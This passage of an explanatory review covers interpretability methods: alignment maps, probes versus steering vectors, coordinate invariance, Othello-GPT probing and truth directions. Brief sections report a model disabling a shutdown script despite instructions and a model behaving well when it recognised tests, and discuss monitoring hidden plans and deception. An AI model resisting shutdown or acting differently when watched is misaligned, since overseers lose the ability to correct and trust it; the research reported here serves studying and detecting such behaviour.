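The last condition requires the algorithm and the network to agree on all ordinary inputs, but different algorithms can meet it. For instance, if the four inputs are single bits, checking whether *x*₁ = *x*₂ has the same truth value as *x*₃ = *x*₄ always gives the same answer as checking whether *x*₁ = *x*₃ has the same truth value as *x*₂ = *x*₄. The two algorithms compute different intermediate values, and interchange interventions are supposed to tell them apart. By the theorem, however, a network that meets the conditions passes the test for both.

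The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since no layer loses information, each activation identifies the input that produced it. The map can therefore look up the value of L for each activation and write it into the coordinate reserved for L. The spare coordinates preserve whatever later steps need. When a researcher swaps in a different value of L, the new combination of coordinates may match no activation that the network normally produces. The reverse map can then be defined to send that combination to an activation from which the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The reachability condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

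A network could memorise the answers to a thousand questions and store only the number of the question, without ever comparing *x*₁ with *x*₂. A suitable map could still contain the result of that comparison for all thousand questions, so the network would be classified as computing L even though the computation is in the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. They therefore trained non-linear maps on real networks, using a small reversible neural network for each map.

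The first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the four-input task more than 99% of the time. With rotations, accuracy for L and R was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, as in earlier work. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The original result therefore supports only a narrower claim, that rotations can't isolate L and R well in the third layer. It doesn't show that the network no longer represents these values separately by then.

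The non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained copy of the network, in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. But training failed to find one of the maps that should exist. For an algorithm that begins by copying *x*₁, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that *x*₁ was present in the activations and that the reversible network was too small to extract it.

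The researchers repeated the test with Pythia, a family of open language models, on the Mary-and-John task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. The algorithm's one intermediate value recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It did somewhat worse on the two smallest models when they were fully trained, possibly because their activations had become harder for the map to use.

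Saved copies of the 410-million-parameter model show how the result depends on the map. The model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the conclusion that the model stores the intermediate value linearly, but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. A weak map will also follow the model's performance more closely than a powerful one, whatever form the representation takes, because it can contribute less. The comparison with untrained models does support the more modest claim that training made the relevant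 information easier to isolate with a rotation. Results from the eight-layer map don't support even that claim, because the map already succeeds before training, when there is nothing to find.

An additional experiment gives a more useful way to separate maps that describe the model from maps that do the task themselves. In the main experiments, the learned maps worked on held-out sentences, but the non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule for finding the giver, which an ordinary held-out test had not revealed.

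So researchers can't make a finding independent of assumptions about encoding by allowing every possible encoding. They can replace linearity with another restriction, such as limiting the map's size or requiring it to work on new names, and check whether the finding still holds. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose the limit. A powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself, so researchers who used probes had the same debate years earlier and never settled it.

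A high score has another limit even when the map is reasonable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and co-authors, 2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. A high score therefore shows that an algorithm fits the network, but not that the network runs only that algorithm or that the researcher has found the only place where it runs.

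### Judging a finding by what it predicts

Some researchers prefer to judge a finding by its results rather than by whether it correctly describes the network's encoding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) takes this position and explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. It recommends tying each project to a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. For a project that aims at understanding, the task can be to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it.

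The team's own work on SAEs shows why. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations using few dictionary entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a given error affected an SAE's usefulness. The team learned more by testing whether a classifier built from a few dictionary entries handled unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, as it should if the entries are the model's real concepts. It mostly didn't. SAEs did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team could reach both results without settling whether features are directions.

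Some findings don't depend on any view of representation. One such finding comes from an experiment in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

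The pragmatic test also rules out the worst alignment maps. A map that finds an algorithm in an untrained network makes no useful prediction about that network's ordinary behaviour, and a map that fails on new names makes false predictions about them. Deciding which predictions to test is difficult. Sutter and colleagues' maps passed on new sentences but failed on new names, so a finding that has passed every test so far may still fail on the next kind of input. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn of a similar problem with proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

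Researchers also rely on assumptions about representation when they explain why an intervention worked. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This increase is an observation that holds whatever the vector represents. The DeepMind post also concludes that the intervention revealed misalignment the tests had missed. This would follow if the vector mainly carried evaluation awareness. If it also carried something like caution, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour, and 8% would be a poor estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

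The question "does it work?" is too coarse, and one critic thinks it is also harmful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when methods compete on a metric, the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produces any understanding. The DeepMind team accepts part of this concern. It agrees that some researchers should continue with basic science, and says it would welcome complex methods that verifiably work.

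Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team has shifted from decomposing models completely towards work likely to help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly and investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong.

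The test of predicting behaviour is harder to apply to these uses. The Gemini researchers could read the model's reasoning, change the prompt and watch the result. A monitor for unspoken plans has to work when the model has neither stated the plan nor acted on it. Researchers can plant plans in a model and test the monitor on it, as they do with hidden goals. But to trust the monitor on another model, they have to assume that the other model encodes its plans in a similar way.

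## Why some measurements change when the coordinates change

Before researchers can say that two models encode something in a similar way, they have to decide which differences between the models matter. Temperature scales pose a simpler version of the same problem. If it is 10 degrees Celsius at dawn and 20 at noon, the second number is twice the first, but in Fahrenheit the numbers are 50 and 68. However, if the temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit.

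*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) argues that claims about representations need a similar check. Researchers can write the same activations in many coordinate systems, so a claim is incomplete until they specify which changes of coordinates count as only redescribing the activations.

### Three groups of transformations

The changes they consider all have the form

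*h*′ = *Ah* + *t*

where *A* is a matrix whose effect can be undone and *t* is a fixed vector added to every activation. An affine transformation allows any such *A* and *t*. It can stretch, shear and shift the space. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, but lengths and angles can change. A similarity requires *A* = *sQ*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection and *s* is a single positive scale factor. It also preserves angles and ratios of lengths. An isometry fixes *s* at 1, so it preserves the lengths themselves.

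When a researcher treats more coordinate changes as different descriptions of the same representation, fewer measurements remain meaningful, but a claim that holds under all those changes is stronger. Yao and colleagues therefore sorted common measurements by the broadest group of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged. The table lists the main entries.

| Widest group | What the measurement needs | Measurements |
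|---|---|---|
| Affine | Straight lines | Rank (how many independent directions the activations vary in); span (the subspace those directions fill); the dimension in which two subspaces intersect |
| Similarity | Angles | Cosines; principal components (the directions of greatest variance); linear CKA (a score for how far two networks agree on which inputs are similar) |
| Isometry | Angles and a unit of length | Norms and distances; steering strength; an SAE's reconstruction loss |

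The activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) illustrate the difference between the first two rows. They vary most along the first axis. Multiplying the second coordinate of each by 3 makes them vary most along the second axis, so the leading principal component turns by 90 degrees. The activations span the whole plane both before and after the rescaling.

Steering strength needs a unit of length because the same coefficient can specify different interventions. The steering method Contrastive Activation Addition equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours, but Activation Addition does not, so a coefficient of 5 means different things in the two methods. The choice of geometry can also determine which features an SAE finds. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports completely different features for a model's output vectors depending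 on whether the researchers rescaled the space first.

Most analyses involve several steps, and the most restrictive one generally limits the conclusion. A researcher can compute a difference of means without using angles. Comparing that vector with another by cosine requires angles, and using its length to set its strength also requires a unit of length. A conclusion that uses all three steps holds only up to isometry, even though the difference of means is defined under any affine transformation.

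### Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each storing one property. The vector (0, 1) is then both the steering vector and the probe for the second property. Let *A* be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which maps (*h*₁, *h*₂) to (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂).

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it changes as they do, and (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). A probe has to return the same reading as before. The second number hasn't changed, so (0, 1) still reads it. Every input gets the same score, and the probe's accuracy is the same. The general rules are

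*v*′ = *Av* for a steering vector, and *w*′ = (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* for a probe

and together they keep the product *w* · *v* constant.

| | Original coordinates | After applying *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for properties 1 and 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Probes for properties 1 and 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0 | 0.71 |
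| Cosine between steering vector 2 and probe 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Product of probe 1 and steering vector 2 | 0 | 0 |

A steering vector is a change in the activation, and a probe is a way of measuring the activation. Software stores both as lists of the same length, which makes it easy to use one as the other. Adding the probe (0, 1) to an activation in the new coordinates has the same effect as adding (−1, 1) in the original ones, which raises the second property but also lowers the first. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently in every coordinate system, except the useless rule that always returns zero. The conversion requires choosing how to define angles and lengths.

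Probe accuracy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the researcher converts the probe by the rule above. Retraining may give a different probe, because the usual training procedure penalises the length of *w*. In the example, the length of probe 1 rises from 1 to 1.41, so it incurs a larger penalty for giving the same readings.

The last row of the table matters most for interference. As with "cat" and "happy" earlier, adding the second property doesn't change the reading of the first, although the two steering vectors are no longer perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show that this can hold for many features at once, even when their representation vectors are highly correlated. A high cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model confuses the two concepts.

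The two kinds of vector can also differ greatly in real models. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring" with the directions that most strongly raise the logit of each concept's name. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the cosines between the two ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, while unrelated directions typically give about ±0.017. Steering with the concept vectors worked only weakly, and only in texts where the concept was already relevant.

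The direction that most raises a logit is a gradient, which changes with the coordinates in the same way as a probe. Its cosine with a concept vector therefore depends on how angles are defined, but its dot product with that vector stays the same when the coordinates change. This dot product approximates how much a small step along the concept vector changes the logit.

### Queries and keys

In the two-number example, a researcher chose to change the coordinates, but in an attention head, the architecture itself allows more than one choice of coordinates. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The products *q* · *k* determine how much attention each position gets. If a researcher stretches every key in some direction and shrinks every query by the same factor in that direction, all the products stay the same, and so does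 the model's output.

The table shows a two-dimensional attention head before and after a researcher multiplies the first coordinate of its keys by 3 and divides the first coordinate of its queries by 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (0.67, 1) |
| Keys A, B, C | (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 1) | (3, 1), (3, −1), (0, 1) |
| Attention scores for A, B, C | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Cosine between A and B | 0 | 0.8 |
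| Sum of each key's cosines with the other two | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 1.12, 0.48, 0 |

The two versions give the same output for every input, so the cosine between A and B describes one setting of the weights, not the function the model computes. Researchers can't avoid this problem by declaring that angles matter. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about the model has to remain true under any change of coordinates the architecture allows.

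Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Rescaling the coordinates then leaves the output the same only if both coordinates in a pair have the same scale factor. Different pairs can still have different factors, so cosines between keys still change. The residual stream is less affected. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its length, so roughly speaking only rotations and one overall change of scale leave the output the same, and both preserve cosines.

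*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* uses a memory-saving method as its main example. A language model keeps the keys of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed deleting the keys with the highest cosine similarity to the others. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, two Llama models lost no more than 0.04% in accuracy when the method removed about 23% of the cache. The developers' explanation is that, in the heads they examined, keys with low cosine similarity to the others tended to get high attention, whatever the query.

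Yao and colleagues don't dispute the performance, only the explanation. In the example above, with room for one key, the method would keep B before the change and C after it, although the attention scores are identical. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by how much attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other:

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = average over queries of (*q* · (*k*₁ − *k*₂))²

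This distance uses only products of queries and keys, so it gives the same result in both versions. If the queries are spread equally in all directions, it is proportional to the ordinary squared distance, and for keys of equal length it ranks pairs the same way cosine similarity does. KeyDiff's success may mean that trained models come close enough to this case. The paper proposes the distance on theoretical grounds and doesn't compare the two rules on a benchmark.

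In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tests what the rescaling can do in practice. Researchers sometimes decide which attention heads to remove from a model by the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes with a head's weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by *c* and dividing its key weights by *c* divides the query gradient by *c* and multiplies the key gradient by *c*. Kim proves that suitable factors can produce any ranking of the heads.

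Kim highlights one of 14 tests, in which two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions. Kim used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each version, and the two selections differed in four heads. After the removal, one version scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Kim chose the rescaling factors, and public models are less unbalanced. Kim needed factors between 0.84 and 1.08 to even out the queries and keys in eight of them. But even the mildest rescalings in the tests changed some rankings.

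### The causal inner product

The output layer has the same freedom as queries and keys. The probability of a token depends on the product emb(*x*) · unemb(*y*), so a researcher can apply *A* to every unemb(*y*) and (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ to every emb(*x*) without changing any probability. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) concluded in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective therefore doesn't determine which angles are meaningful. They proposed using a "causal" inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

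To find one, they assumed that the language of a randomly chosen word reveals almost nothing about its gender. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they picked the simplest:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*

*C* is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. Since *C* changes along with the coordinates, the result is the same in every coordinate system. The inner product also lets us convert between the two kinds of vector, since multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by *C*⁻¹ gives a steering vector. In LLaMA-2 7B, steering from male to female this way made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't affect "King" relative to "king".

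Under this rescaling, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular, and so were random concepts tested later. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to categories. Making "animal" more likely shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". For hundreds of noun categories in Gemma-2B, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

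Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories of emotions and on nonsense categories with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They found much the same geometry in both, and again with an untrained, random output matrix. They argue that this happens because whitening pushes all the token vectors towards being perpendicular. If whitening made them exactly perpendicular, the three words could have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector for their category would be the average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The difference between "toaster" and the category would be (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with the category vector would be 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the predicted relation would hold exactly even though the category is meaningless. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening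 can't make all its token vectors perpendicular, but in a space this large most of them will be nearly perpendicular.

In a reply, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described two new ones. The first replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the resulting cosines were far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial. If a category and its random "parent" have perpendicular vectors of length one, the difference between them has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, whatever the words mean.

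In the second, more informative baseline, the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words and estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its members, so a parent category's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The shuffled cosines moved to about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. High dimensions and whitening alone can't explain this difference, which shows that words in a category share something that carries over to members left out of the sample.

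However, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found approximately the same perpendicularity in vectors built only from how often words occur together, so the cause need not be a special mechanism for hierarchy. The predicted relation also didn't hold when Gangloff applied the estimator to mathematical structures, which are defined by whole texts rather than single tokens. The narrower finding that survives is that, in the final layer, the vectors of related words share structure that random vectors lack. Near-perpendicular categories are not by themselves evidence that the model organises concepts in a hierarchy.

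### The weights that training actually produced

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's weights are facts, but they are facts about the weights together with the training procedure. Anyone who wants to generalise from these angles has to show that they are stable across random seeds and training runs, which the paper says researchers rarely do. A researcher with one trained model may see no reason to care about other weights that would compute the same function, since KeyDiff, for example, runs on the keys that the model actually has.

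Training may well favour some coordinate systems. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, point out that unrelated concepts tend to be almost perpendicular in LLaMA-2 even under the ordinary inner product, which the training objective doesn't single out. Comparing models trained with different seeds could show whether a particular angle recurs. But an angle that recurs in every run with Adam might still change under a different optimiser, because Adam, as Singh found, is sensitive to the choice of coordinates.

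## Probe results

Changing the coordinates of the activations doesn't affect a probe's accuracy, as long as the researcher converts the probe too. Relabeling the data can change the accuracy substantially. For example, linear probes on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, were more accurate when researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

### Othello-GPT

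In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so one move can change the colour of discs far away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream to continue move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. Its first-choice move was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second model, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

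The researchers then trained probes at each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear and others had one hidden layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later probed the same model for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the current player's point of view. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe misclassified on held-out data.

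| Network | Labels | Probe | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Black, white, empty | Linear | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| Untrained | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Trained | Black, white, empty | Linear | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Trained | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Trained | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

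An error rate of about 20% may look respectable, but a probe could come close to it without knowing anything about colour. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right on 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 76.5% of squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right on 77–80%, and Nanda and colleagues give 74–75% for the same kind of probe. (The 62% that Lee and colleagues quote as the bottom of the range comes from the activation before the first layer.)

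A piece's colour is the product of its owner and whose turn it is, so a linear probe that can read both gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, its accuracy could reach 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.75 = 88%. Ordinary training doesn't achieve even that, because neither the owner nor the turn alone carries any information about the colour. "Mine", for example, is black on half the turns and white on the other half. The training loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives both a weight of zero, and it can then only guess the colour.

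A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. If *o* is the owner and *t* the turn, each +1 or −1, then

|*o* + *t*| − |*o* − *t*| = 2 × *o* × *t*

Four hidden ReLU units are enough to compute the left side. This would explain how the nonlinear probes recovered the colour from a network that stores only the owner and the turn as directions.

The results of Nanda and colleagues add to the measurements in the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues without contradicting them. They do contradict at least one conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from those measurements, although Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the paper.

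| Claim in the 2022 paper | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probes recover the board with as little as 1.7% error | Stands | It is a count on held-out positions |
| Linear probes do poorly | Narrowed | This is true of black and white, but not of mine and yours |
| If the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form | Withdrawn | Owner and turn determine the board, and linear probes can read the owner |
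| The representation is "nonlinear in an essential way" | Reinterpreted | The nonlinearity comes from the choice of labels |
| The representation affects the predicted moves | Stands | Linear and nonlinear interventions agree |

A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, or even that the network stores it nonlinearly.

"Linearly encoded" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes the squared distance linearly and the distance nonlinearly. People find distance the more natural feature, but that doesn't make the nonlinear description a better account of the network's computation.

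This is why Lee and colleagues want the feature, test data and tolerated error stated for each claim. With a tolerance of 2%, the probe for "mine, yours, empty" passes after layer 4, and the probe for "black, white, empty" fails at every layer. The result also depends on the test data. If the test contained only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label and the colour probe would pass too.

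The result holds in more than one trained model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the new labels work even on a one-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence of a learned board layout in seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, retrained on Othello moves.

### How much of the work the probe does

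If the nonlinear probes multiplied owner by turn, they computed part of what Li and colleagues attributed to the network. A much larger probe could in principle compute the whole board from traces of the moves in the activations. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong, hardly better than linear probes, so they couldn't reconstruct the board from scratch. But this test could not detect the multiplication, because multiplying by the turn helps only after the network has computed the owner.

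In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more direct test of what a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

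| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it can memorise almost any set of tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar, even though the measurement is correct. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

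A control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

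Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". They treat probing as a measurement of information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

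*T* is the property, such as part of speech, and *R* is the representation. *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

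The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe given only a fixed vector for each word reduced it to 0.39 bits. Context therefore contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, the BERT probe did no better than the fixed-vector probe. This can't happen with perfect probes, because the BERT vectors also identify the word, so the result shows how much the estimates depend on the training data.

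The same theory limits what probing can reveal. If no two sentences produce the same BERT vectors, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure a property of language, not of BERT. Similarly, the moves in Othello determine the board, so any network whose activations differ between games contains full information about every square, even if it is untrained. The drop in linear-probe error from about 20% to 1% after relabelling therefore shows that a linear probe can extract the new labels more easily, not that the activations contain more information about them.

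Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but don't do so themselves. One way to define it is to restrict probes to linear functions. This is partly justified in a transformer, because each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream before applying its nonlinearity. Selectivity is less suitable as a definition. Pimentel and colleagues point out that it penalises memorisation, which learning words requires. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to run more checks, but it doesn't show that the probe learned the task entirely on its own.

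### From readable to used

Even a simple and selective probe shows only that information is available in an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the second of which records whether the text is French, and every later layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe for French would be 100% accurate, but deleting the number would never change the output. Showing that a model uses the information therefore requires an intervention.

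For 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations from layer 4 onwards until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues added their linear probes' directions to the residual stream and got 0.10 errors when flipping a disc. The two methods rest on different assumptions about how the model encodes the board, so their agreement is good evidence that the model uses its encoding of the board.

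However, the model doesn't rely only on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read all 64 squares correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. Changing the board in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the model first updates the board and then predicts the moves. That description doesn't fully cover the late game, where the board influences the moves but something else seems to contribute too.

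A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues had to change more than one layer before the predictions matched the new board, possibly because later layers could still use the original information or undo the change. If they had changed only one layer, they might have concluded that the model does not use the board state.

### Truth

Truth is harder to isolate than the state of an Othello square, because true statements also tend to be familiar and probable. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used only simple, uncontroversial statements, such as that a city is in a certain country. They first patched activations between a false statement about Chicago and a true one about Toronto, to find where a swap changed the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". One such place was the punctuation at the end of the statement, so they studied the activations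 there.

In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate groups along the directions in which the activations varied most. The same axis often separated them across several topics. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, and interventions could make a model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

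In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separated true from false statements about cities pointed the opposite way for negated versions of those statements. By layer 12 the two axes were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations also encode something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

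A small calculation shows how this could produce all three patterns. Let truth be +1 or −1, and let association be +*a* or −*a*. A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements points along (1, *a*), so it gives these scores:

| Statement | Truth | Association | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | 1 | *a* | 1 + *a*² |
| Plain, false | −1 | −*a* | −1 − *a*² |
| Negated, true | 1 | −*a* | 1 − *a*² |
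| Negated, false | −1 | *a* | −1 + *a*² |

The probe classifies every plain statement correctly for any value of *a*. If *a* is 2, a true negated statement scores −3 and the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If *a* is 1, every negated statement scores 0 and the two axes are perpendicular. If *a* is 0.5, a true negated statement scores 0.75 and the probe works. The observed sequence would therefore occur if the association signal were strong in early layers and then weakened relative to truth. Training on plain and negated statements together cancels the association and leaves (1, 0), which works on both.

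Association is truth multiplied by +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones, just as colour in Othello is owner multiplied by turn. A model could store association but not truth, and a probe tested only on plain statements would still appear to detect truth perfectly. Marks and Tegmark note that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not".

A single truth direction is too simple for layer 12, where the data need at least two dimensions, but it may describe later layers well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in a common direction. Negated statements help distinguish truth from probability. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the larger model assigned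 to plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe that works on both can't be relying on probability alone.

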